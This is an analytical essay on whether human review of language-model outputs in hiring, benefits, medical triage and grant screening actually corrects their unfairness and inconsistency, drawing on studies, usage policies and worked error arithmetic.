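# Human Review of Language-Model Decision Support: Stakes, Fairness and Consistency

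## Language models as decision aids, and the case for human review

Language-model decision support is the use of a language model's output to inform a decision that a person formally makes. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a job description and a CV, it can continue the text with an assessment of the candidate. Employers, hospitals and public offices can use such programs to work through job applicants, patients or benefit claimants faster than staff could alone. Usually, a recruiter, doctor or official then sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. This step is human review, often called "human in the loop", and the person who does it is the reviewer. The model, the reviewer and the rules that connect them make up a workflow.

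People often propose human review because they worry that a model's output may be unfair to some groups or may vary for no good reason. They reason that the model's faults matter less if a person makes the final decision. How far that is true depends a good deal on what the reviewer receives.

### Kinds of output

In triage, a model sorts cases so that some reach a person first, some later and some never. A hospital might use a model to read referral letters and move suspected cancers to the front of the queue. Ranking puts cases in order, so that a letting agent, for example, receives eighty rental applications listed from strongest to weakest. A recommendation names an action, such as "interview this candidate". Highlighting marks cases or passages for attention without hiding the rest. For example, a model might mark the one sentence in a long medical record that mentions an allergy. Summarising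 replaces a long text with a short one, so that a caseworker reads one page about an asylum claim before, or instead of, a ninety-page file.

Some outputs are flags, which report a feature of the case ("risk of violence") without recommending an action. These kinds of output overlap in practice. A single hiring product might summarise each CV, score it and recommend whom to interview. If the letting agent reads only the top ten applications, the ranking has become triage, and the other seventy applicants are excluded without anyone deciding to exclude them. The kinds differ mainly in how much of the original case the reviewer still sees, which ranges from all of it with highlighting to possibly none of it with triage.

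### Why the output can be unfair or inconsistent

Unfairness comes largely from the training text, which people wrote and which reflects who held which jobs and how others described them. A model that learns to predict this text picks up the same associations. It can apply them without being told an applicant's race, because a name or a student society can indicate it. Inconsistency has other causes. A model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then usually draws one at random, so the same case can get different answers when submitted twice (a failure of repeatability). The answer may also change when someone rewords the instructions or reorders the candidates, even though neither is relevant to the case (a failure of invariance). Suppliers also replace their models with new versions, which may assess this month's applicants differently from last month's. Reducing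 the randomness improves repeatability but does little for the other problems.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured the unfairness in one setting. They used three language models that turn each text into a list of numbers, which lets a program measure how closely a CV matches a job description. The CVs described similarly qualified men and differed in names and in membership of racial or ethnic associations. Equal treatment would have given White candidates 50 per cent of the preferences. For high-status jobs, White candidates got 83.5 per cent against Black candidates, 76.5 per cent against Asian candidates and 61 per cent against Hispanic candidates. Models that write out a recommendation in words work differently and might show larger or smaller gaps.

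### Who relies on human review

Wilson and colleagues describe keeping a human in the loop as the prevailing guidance for AI in hiring. They cite a US risk-management framework and the European Union's AI Act, which legally requires human oversight of some systems. They report that, besides catching errors, a person can adapt to local circumstances, answer for the decision, and give reasons that the applicant can challenge. They also cite a 2024 survey by the CV-writing service Resume Builder in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Human review is therefore common, but the figure does not measure how much reading reviewers do.

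The companies that supply the models also require human review in their terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, covers what the company calls high-risk recommendations, including those for screening, ranking or rejecting job candidates, setting triage or waiting-list priority, and determining eligibility for public benefits. Before anyone acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the affected individual that AI produced the recommendation.

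Anthropic does not apply these requirements to internal drafting, summarising or analysis that is not itself the final recommendation. It also waives review, where the law allows, for certain wholly favourable outcomes, such as granting a benefit, but not for a reduced amount or an approval with conditions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes in the new version as clarifications, but at least one looks larger. An earlier *usage policy update* confined the review requirement to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text omits that limit, which matters for hiring software that one company sells to another.

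OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are briefer. They prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, medicine, insurance, housing and essential government services, and the rule covers any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to services. OpenAI does not define review there or state what the reviewer must know. Anthropic separately bans discriminatory practices in general terms. Neither company requires the output to pass a test of fairness or repeatability before the reviewer sees it.

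Public bodies have used human review in response to an actual finding of disparity. The clearest case involves a fraud model rather than a language model. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit, to new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes the model that scores these requests as a supervised binary classifier. It takes details of the claim and returns a probability of fraud. The workflow is ordinary triage, in which an employee approves or declines high-risk requests. Before DWP had such tools, it required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment first.

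In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compared how often the model referred each group's requests to employees as high-risk, and how often employees refused the referred requests. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but employees refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate (a ratio of 0.97, not statistically different from 1). The pattern was worse for age, as the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet employees were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's referred requests.

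The department concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination, and called the fact that a human always decides the "ultimate safeguard". It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the age and nationality gaps, and it had designed the review with some care. Employees do not receive a risk score or know that the model sent them the case, and the department mixes in a random sample of low-risk requests. But it had also responded to an earlier finding with the assurance that a human always makes the decision, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports.

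That assurance is limited in two ways. First, when employees refuse both groups at the same rate, the gap in referrals also appears among people whose requests were in order. A non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely as a UK national to have a request stopped and then approved. The effect on each person was small, since the median delay was one day. Second, the department counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses the payment, so if employees shared a bias with the model, the comparison would not reveal it.

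The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, later looked into the model and accepted the department's position, closing the matter in August 2026 with no further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That is some comfort, but other details of a claim can correlate with nationality and produce a gap between nationalities even if the model doesn't use nationality itself. The evidence behind the assurances is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

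The same reply is still used. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 answer in which the department told MPs that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November the department was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and that staff would make all the decisions.

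### The argument in five premises

The argument from "a person decides" to "the model's faults matter less" needs five premises, and none of these organisations states them all.

1. The model's faults reach a person before they do harm.
2. The output leaves that person free to judge.
3. The person corrects the faults.
4. Only the final outcome needs to be fair and consistent.
5. The review really takes place.

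A model whose output a person reviews may meet a lower standard of fairness and consistency than a model that decides alone.

Premise 1 depends on which cases the workflow sends to a person, which the phrase "a human makes the final decision" does not specify. The benefits model sends an employee the requests it rates badly, so a claimant it wrongly flags gets a human decision before losing any money. Anthropic's exemption for favourable outcomes follows the same logic. With a hiring shortlist, by contrast, the recruiter sees only the candidates the model rated highly, so nobody reviews those it wrongly rejected.

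Premise 2 requires, among other things, that reviewers have formal authority to change the output, which Anthropic demands. The DWP went further and hid the score from its employees. Few language-model workflows can do the same, because a summary or recommendation is useless to a reviewer who isn't allowed to read it. The reviewer therefore starts from the model's account of the case, and how much freedom to judge remains is an open question.

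The argument depends mostly on Premise 3. Wilson and colleagues point out that reviewers may have biases of their own, and report that people often went along with a biased recommender. Whatever their attitudes, reviewers also normally see only one case and one answer. Analysts found the ratio of 2.27 only by counting a year's requests, and no employee could have found it in a single file. Likewise, a reviewer who reads one output cannot know that a second run would have produced the opposite. A reviewer can, however, catch a fault visible in the case itself, such as a qualification missing from a summary, if the original is at hand.

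Unlike the others, the fourth premise is a claim about what matters, so measurement alone cannot settle it. One argument for it is that an applicant cares about getting the job, and a bad first draft that someone corrects does that applicant no harm. But a claimant whose payment arrives a day late, after a check that a similar claimant did not face, may still have a complaint even though the outcome was right. The DWP seems to accept this in part, since it monitors delays as well as refusals.

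Premise 5 needs stating because the reasons for buying the model work against it. Wilson and colleagues cite a company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90 per cent with AI screening tools. Savings on that scale presumably leave less time for reading applications. A rule that requires review without saying what counts as review gives an employer little reason to spend time on it.

The premises may hold only in part, and then the standard drops by less than one might expect. Suppose people would accept a model that decided alone if it wronged no more than 1 applicant in 100. If reviewers correct a share *s* of all its faults and add none of their own, the model can make up to 1/(1 − *s*) faults per 100 applicants and still meet that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the faults reach a reviewer and that the reviewer corrects half of those, a share called the catch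 rate. Then *s* is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the model may make about 1.7 faults per 100. For the model to be allowed ten times as many faults as it would be without review, *s* would have to be 0.9, so reviewers would have to see nearly every fault and correct nearly all of those they see.

### A running example

A firm receives 1,000 applications for 10 posts. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, which might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. All the applicants are equally qualified, so merit cannot explain a difference in how the two groups fare. A language model reads every application and shortlists 100. A recruiter then reads those 100 and hires 10.

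A group's selection rate at a given stage is the share of its members who pass that stage. Each group therefore has one rate for the model's shortlist, another for the recruiter's choice, and a third for the whole workflow from application to job. The recruiter can reject anyone on the shortlist but never opens the other 900 applications. On a plain reading of Anthropic's policy, this would not be enough, because the policy lists rejecting a candidate among the recommendations that a qualified person must review. The firm could still truthfully tell all 1,000 applicants that a person made every hiring decision.

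## How the stakes change when a person makes the final choice

In the running example, Premise 1 (the model's faults reach a person before they do harm) holds for the 100 applicants on the shortlist but fails for the 900 whose applications the recruiter never opens. How much this failure matters depends on the stakes.

### What makes up the stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how much harm a mistake would do, how many people it would affect, whether it can be undone, and who is accountable for it. Having a person make the final choice can change all four, though not always for the better.

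A lost job or a missed diagnosis is just as harmful when a person has reviewed the decision, but a reviewer who sees the case in time can replace a large harm with a smaller one. For example, the DWP's wrongly flagged claimants could face a short delay instead of a refusal. Review can also raise the stakes. OpenAI and Anthropic require it for high-stakes uses of their models, so the promise of review is part of the reason those models are used in decisions where errors do the most harm.

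A careless recruiter harms the applicants to one firm, but a model can harm many more people by repeating the same misjudgement at every firm that uses it. Separate reviewers at those firms can correct the misjudgement, but only in the cases they see.

People can often undo an error only if someone notices it in time. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, gives an example from New Zealand, where an employee has 90 days to raise most grievances with an employer. A caller who lost a job 80 days ago contacts a law firm, and the firm's AI intake assistant replies that the case does not fit its criteria. No lawyer sees the enquiry. Ten days later, the caller can proceed only with the employer's consent or official permission. If the assistant had wrongly accepted the enquiry, a lawyer would have spotted the mistake at the first meeting.

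Having a person make the final choice seems most obviously to settle who is responsible, since that person can be named. Whether they could have prevented an error is a separate question that depends on where in the workflow they are involved.

### How many errors are left

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer can achieve. Let N_f be the number of cases the model filters out unseen, and e_f the share of them it gets wrong. Let N_r be the number of cases the reviewer reads, and e_r the model's error rate among those. The reviewer corrects a share c of the errors (the catch rate) and wrongly overturns a share n of the outputs that were correct. The number of errors left after review is then

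N_f·e_f + N_r·[e_r(1 − c) + (1 − e_r)n]

The first term counts the errors nobody saw. Inside the brackets are the errors the reviewer missed and the errors the reviewer added.

In the firm's case, we now assume that applicants are not all equally qualified, so a rejection can be wrong on the merits. If the model wrongly rejects 27 of the 900 (3 per cent), and 20 of the 100 people on the shortlist do not belong there, it makes 47 errors. The recruiter checks the shortlist before the interviews and removes 12 of the 20 weak candidates (a catch rate of 60 per cent), but also removes 4 of the 80 good ones (5 per cent). That leaves 27 + 8 + 4 = 39 errors.

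A recruiter who catches 60 per cent of the errors that reach them therefore reduces the total by only 17 per cent, and even a perfect recruiter would leave 27 errors. By the reasoning used earlier for a model that decides alone, this review would justify allowing the model about 1.2 times as many errors. Even 60 per cent may be too high an estimate, since Wilson and colleagues report that people go along with a biased recommender.

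The total also doesn't show that the review helped the firm but left good applicants slightly worse off. The firm would have wasted time interviewing the 20 weak candidates on the shortlist. The number of people wrongly turned away rose from 27 before the review to 31 after it, because the recruiter could remove names but not add any.

Having the recruiter read the 900 rejections as well would increase the total number of errors. Even if the recruiter found all 27 wrong rejections, overturning 5 per cent of the 873 correct ones would add 44 new errors. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it adds, that is, if e_r·c is greater than (1 − e_r)n, which is hard to achieve when the model is rarely wrong. But the 44 new errors would be unnecessary interviews, while the 27 wrong rejections deny people a chance at a job. Most people would probably accept that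 exchange, so a workflow should be judged on how serious its errors are as well as how many there are.

### Where the person stands in the workflow

The people concerned are safest when a reviewer reads every case in full and the model only adds flags or highlights. N_f is then zero and premise 1 holds completely, but this arrangement saves little labour. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied employers who received an average of 2,404 applications per position, and concluded that people could not feasibly review them all. Full reading suits a hospital ward or a small tribunal better than mass recruitment.

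When reviewers read only a shortlist, the only errors they cannot see are wrong rejections. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds medical research, reviewers instead read the proposals that the model would reject, and everything else goes to ordinary peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how three language models, of an older type that classifies text but does not write it, learned from past proposals and their scores. If all three put a new proposal in the bottom class, two experienced evaluators look at it, and either can return it to the competition on a reasonable doubt.

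The foundation first ran the system in the background during its 2022 call, while every proposal still went through normal peer review, so it could later check how the rejected proposals had fared. The models flagged 116 of the 546 proposals, and the evaluators kept 30 of them. None of those 30 reached the final interviews, but one of the 86 that the evaluators agreed to discard went on to win funding. The evaluators also voted to discard another eventual winner, one of the unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in. Both projects differed a good deal from what the programme normally funds.

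The one flagged proposal that mattered most was not caught, although a single case proves little. The screen as a whole did better than chance, since 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners at the programme's success rate of roughly 5 per cent.

The foundation has used the system on live proposals since 2023, when it flagged 98 of 493 for rejection and evaluators rescued 35. In 2025, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, it flagged 122 of 714, and evaluators rescued 46. Evaluators overturned more than a third of the model's rejections in both years, so they were not simply approving its decisions. But nobody can tell from these figures how many good proposals the foundation lost, because nobody fully reviewed the discarded ones. The foundation also plans to retrain the models every year, using earlier removals among the examples of weak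 proposals. A wrong rejection that evaluators miss could therefore make similar rejections more likely the following year.

At a workshop after the trial, evaluators objected that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal might prejudice them, and they discussed not being told. The foundation replied that they would then have to read each proposal as thoroughly as a peer reviewer, which would defeat the purpose. Instead, it encouraged them to rescue any proposal they were unsure about, because a wrong removal may lose a valuable project, while an unnecessary peer review only takes up some experts' time. This is a sensible response to the arithmetic above, because a high n does little damage when a mistaken rescue only leads to an extra review. However, it also saves peer reviewers less work. In 2025 the foundation spared them 76 of 714 proposals, or about 11 per cent.

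A model can also show people every case and decide only the order in which they read them. The harm from a bad ordering is delay, which the error formula leaves out. Suppose a clinic answers 10 patient messages an hour and has 100 waiting. If the model puts an urgent message in ninetieth place, the patient waits nine hours, compared with an average of about five if the order were random. The catch rate could still be 100 per cent, because the doctor will recognise the mistake on opening the message, but by then the patient has already waited. The delay hardly matters for a repeat prescription, but for a stroke the delay itself causes injury.

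Too many false alarms also delay urgent patients in a queue. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with practising doctors on questions such as whether a patient needed to be seen in person. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. The test did not involve a queue, but the clinic example shows how such errors could affect one. If 10 of the clinic's 100 messages are urgent and the model marks exactly those 10, an urgent patient waits about half an hour on average. If it marks 40, including the right 10, the average wait for an urgent patient is about two hours. If the staff go home before reaching the end of the queue, the model's marks also affect which messages they read that day.

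### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

Selective review is meant to use people's time where it does the most good. The workflow accepts the model's answers when the model seems reliable and sends the others to a reviewer. This depends on recognising the unreliable answers, and one common method is to give two models the same question and check whether their answers differ.

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a workflow that sends a patient's message to a person when two models disagree on how to classify it. The models sorted 300 messages to an online medical service into four classes: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. If both models chose the same class, the workflow accepted it. Across five pairs of models, between 32.0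 and 42.7 per cent of the messages went to a person.

The study scored the results by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare emergencies count as much as common self-care questions. A class's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the model correctly identifies with the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In the pair that gained most, the better model scored 0.464 alone, and selective review raised this to 0.708. No people took part in the review. The calculation assumed that every message sent for review received the correct answer, so 0.708 is an upper bound, as Zhou and Li acknowledge. They add that real reviewers might be less consistent because the messages they receive are disproportionately ambiguous.

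Even with infallible reviewers, the score is well below 1 because the models often agreed on a wrong answer. When two models agreed, they were right only 53.8 to 59.9 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. In the pair that scored 0.708, 57.3 per cent of the messages skipped review and 43.6 per cent of those were misclassified, so a quarter of all the patients received a wrong classification that nobody would have checked.

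Agreement between models was reliable for messages classed as self-care, but when two models agreed that a clinician should review a message within 48 hours, they were right only about one time in four. Zhou and Li therefore suggest that people should see every message labelled urgent or an emergency, whether or not the models agree. Some of the errors were harmless or overcautious, and no clinician checked the reference answers. The models were also small or inexpensive, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably make fewer mistakes.

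Better models would not necessarily make agreement between them a better test. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they should make fewer errors, but comparing their answers may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

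### One model in many organisations

Shared errors also matter to people who apply to several organisations. Those rejected by one employer usually hope the next will judge them differently. If both employers use the same model in the same way, the second application may be little more than a repeat of the first.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had each chosen a quarter of the applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have had no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, the figure was around 20 per cent. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75 per cent, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of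 the excluded applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion was an error.

There is now evidence from real hiring too, though it concerns software that scores online games, not language models. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose models assessed 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Employers made the final decisions but typically rejected anyone the models did not recommend. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. In 42 cases, different companies were using the same model. By contrast, when the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, the pattern of repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

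The effect was real but moderate. In a simulation with about 940 of the applicants, each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the company's 495 models. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Human review could help a good deal if the reviewers see the rejected cases. Suppose ten firms use the same model, and it underrates an applicant. If a reviewer at each firm reads the application and has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the error, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If the reviewers read only shortlists, the applicant is certain to be rejected by all ten firms. The calculation assumes that the reviewers err independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same persuasive but mistaken assessment.

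Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that worries about exclusion are mostly misplaced. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will go without whether or not the employers share a model, because once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up. They also doubt that having a person read your application matters much if you still don't get the job. On that view, the firm's 27 unseen errors look less serious. If all 107 applicants who deserved a place on the shortlist had had an equal chance at the 10 jobs, the 27 who were left off would have won two or three of them.

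This argument works well for the number of people excluded, but less well elsewhere. Banks have no fixed number of loans to give, so a shared model that underrates someone can reduce the total number of people who obtain credit. It also matters whether the same people are excluded each time. Ten people who are out of work for a year suffer more than ten who are out of work for a month and are then replaced by a different ten. Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that using a single model loses information that could be pooled from several different ones. The evidence for that objection is mixed. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, although those models shared many errors. Applicants who found jobs also got ones they liked better when all firms used one model.

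### Who answers for an error

When a person signs the decision, the applicant has someone to hold responsible, but Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this may be the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people behind it.

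One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators turned off pumps that were supplying water to an overheating reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them because it stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. A single case like this shows that operators can be blamed for failures that also had other causes, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

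A reviewer who sees only a model's summary is in a similar position to those operators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot recommended a medicine unsafe for the patient. Whether the blame is fair depends on whether the nurse had the patient's record, the time to read it and the authority to refuse.

Reviewers' sense of responsibility is not a reliable guide to any of this. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with a single action felt less responsible for a crash than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Yet everyone answered the questions just after an emergency in which every available action led to a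 crash. A small amount of choice seems to be enough to make people feel responsible, even for an outcome they could not have prevented. An organisation could exploit this by giving reviewers an "override" button and no time to use it, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

Defenders of human review reasonably argue that a named decision-maker makes a decision contestable. An applicant can ask a person for reasons, point out a mistake and request another look, but can't do any of this with a bare score. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people need to know how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy they can understand. Meeting these needs requires people with the power to change the result.

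But this mainly supports having someone to appeal to, who for the sake of impartiality probably shouldn't be the person who made the original decision. A person can also hear an appeal against a fully automated decision. *The right to human decision* lists this kind of appeal as one form of the right, separate from a right to opt out of AI decisions or a ban on machines in certain kinds of decision. Involving a person in the first decision can even make it harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the applicant then has to understand how that person used the model's recommendation. An applicant told only that "our recruiter decided" may never learn that a model ranked them four-hundredth.

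Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that applicants to the "la Caixa" Foundation should be able to contest a removal, although the foundation's ordinary peer review offers no such right. They argue that applicants need this right despite two human checks, because the checks are shallow and the evaluators have an incentive to agree with the algorithm.

A named reviewer can therefore be useful to an applicant without being the right person to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes oversight, a control that an organisation has to operate, from accountability, which stays with the organisation. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between those who deploy an AI agent and the person who reviews its proposals. In the firm's case the division seems fairly clear. Of the 39 errors left after review, the recruiter missed 8 and added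 4, and can be expected to explain those 12. The other 27 arose because the firm decided that nobody would read the rejected applications.

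## Recommendations, flags and summaries

Holding the recruiter responsible for those 12 errors is fair only if the model's output left the recruiter free to decide otherwise, as premise 2 assumes. Even a reviewer with full authority to change the output can defer to the model's wording, or decide from an account of the case that lacks an important fact.

### The same advice as an instruction and as a flag

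Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether wording matters. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online and gave each person eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to choose between sending medical help and sending the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

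The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. Further training (fine-tuning) on 2,000 short sentences was enough to make it suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Another version had no such bias. Some participants saw the output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). There were five groups, one for each combination of model and wording and one that received no advice.

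The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, comparing African-American men with Caucasian men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 30 per cent of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean about 40 per cent for African-American men. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Participants and men in crisis | No advice | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
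|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups significantly differently. Biased recommendations produced a significant disparity in all four comparisons, but biased flags produced none. Clinical experience did not noticeably protect against the effect of biased recommendations.

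A disparity can be significant under one wording and not the other even if the wording had no effect, so the two need to be compared directly. A rough comparison using the published intervals shows a clear difference between recommendations and flags for Muslim men. For African-American men, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts).

There is stronger evidence that people follow flags less than recommendations. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.82, and the odds for a non-expert by 3.82. Biased flags multiplied those odds by 0.87 and 0.99, which amounts to no effect. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports Adam's explanation that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag leaves room for the participant's own interpretation.

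But people also followed flags less when the model was unbiased. Unbiased recommendations multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for non-experts, while unbiased flags multiplied them by only 1.57 and 1.18. The last figure is not significantly different from 1, so non-experts may have ignored the flags. Ignoring flags keeps out the model's bias but also loses any help it could give. The clinicians' results are more encouraging, since they gave some weight to the unbiased flags and none to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. A subtler bias might not have made them suspicious.

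The summaries also stated race outright and mentioned religion in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim". The researchers acknowledge that a name or an accent might have brought out prejudices that these descriptions did not. GPT-2 is long out of date, but its age matters less because participants saw only a short fixed message. However, current models can add fluent reasons to their advice, and no direct replication with one seems to exist.

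Withholding recommendations can have a downside too. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians to decide under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When clinicians saw a running display of the patient's information and then a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no support (interval 1.21 to 2.70). When they saw only the display, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was inconclusive.

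The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions but switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. Most had already made up their minds, because the recommendation appeared only at the end of the case. A recommendation may leave reviewers freer to decide for themselves if it arrives after they have formed a view. However, the experiment was small, and its recommendations were not biased against any group.

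### Descriptions also carry values

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) gives a philosophical account of the same distinction. Prescriptive support answers the question "What should I do?", so it depends on an assumed aim, a set of acceptable means and a way of weighing the drawbacks. Descriptive support supplies information that could justify several different actions. If a model classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous", the doctor can still remove it, monitor it or leave it alone.

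Zeiser holds that a decision belongs to a person when it expresses that person's own value-judgements. In one example, Susan is a recruiter who cares about gender balance and team spirit and is wary of workaholics. She uses a tool that ranks applicants, but doesn't know how it weighs experience against other qualities. If she follows its suggestions, the decision is less hers, even if the tool has every fact right. On this view, reviewers can lose the freedom to judge even when the model makes no errors, so measuring how many errors they catch would not detect the loss, even if they caught them all.

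Descriptions can have a similar effect. Someone has to choose what a model should detect, which data it learns from and whether it should meet a standard of fairness, and Zeiser argues that these choices involve values as well as facts. The point at which a flag appears is a simple example. Let p be the probability that a mole is cancerous, L the harm of missing a cancer and F the harm of a false alarm. Flagging the mole does less expected harm than staying silent when

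p·L > (1 − p)·F, or equivalently p > F/(F + L)

A developer who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm will set the flag to appear when the probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent. A doctor who thinks it is only four times as bad would want it to appear at 20 per cent. But the doctor sees only the words "potentially cancerous" and may not know that the developer has already made this trade-off.

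This objection weakens the distinction but doesn't remove it. The doctor can still choose what to do about the mole, so she has more freedom than if she were instructed to operate. Zeiser also accepts that people always rely to some extent on others' value-judgements, for example when they use scientific studies, and suggests that a decision can be more or less one's own. A decision is more the reviewer's own if the reviewer understands and agrees with the values in the tool, or can adjust the tool to fit their own values.

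### What a summary leaves out

Summaries can influence decisions because reviewers can use their judgement only on what they see. Reviewers who disagree with a recommendation at least know what it was, but they may not know what a summary left out. Summaries still seem the most harmless kind of support because they recommend nothing, and some laws exempt tools that only summarise or route cases.

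In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether changing a person's gender changed the summaries that models wrote about them. The study used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs, from the records of a London local authority. A model rewrote each description with the gender swapped and everything else the same. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave nearly 30,000 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two models were older.

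Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's did. Gemma used about 5 per cent more words related to physical health and 8 per cent more related to mental health in its summaries about men. These average differences are modest, but some pairs of summaries differed considerably. In one pair, the summary for a man in hospital after a fall listed treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for an otherwise identical woman referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once.

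Gemma mostly omitted facts rather than inventing them. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones across all four models' summaries. A care manager who reads the woman's summary has no reason to suspect a problem, because nothing in it is false and the manager will never see the male version. Rickman did not measure whether such summaries change the care people receive. A later meeting with the person should correct some false impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of them. The models were small, and Llama 3's result shows that a model can do this task without a measurable gender gap.

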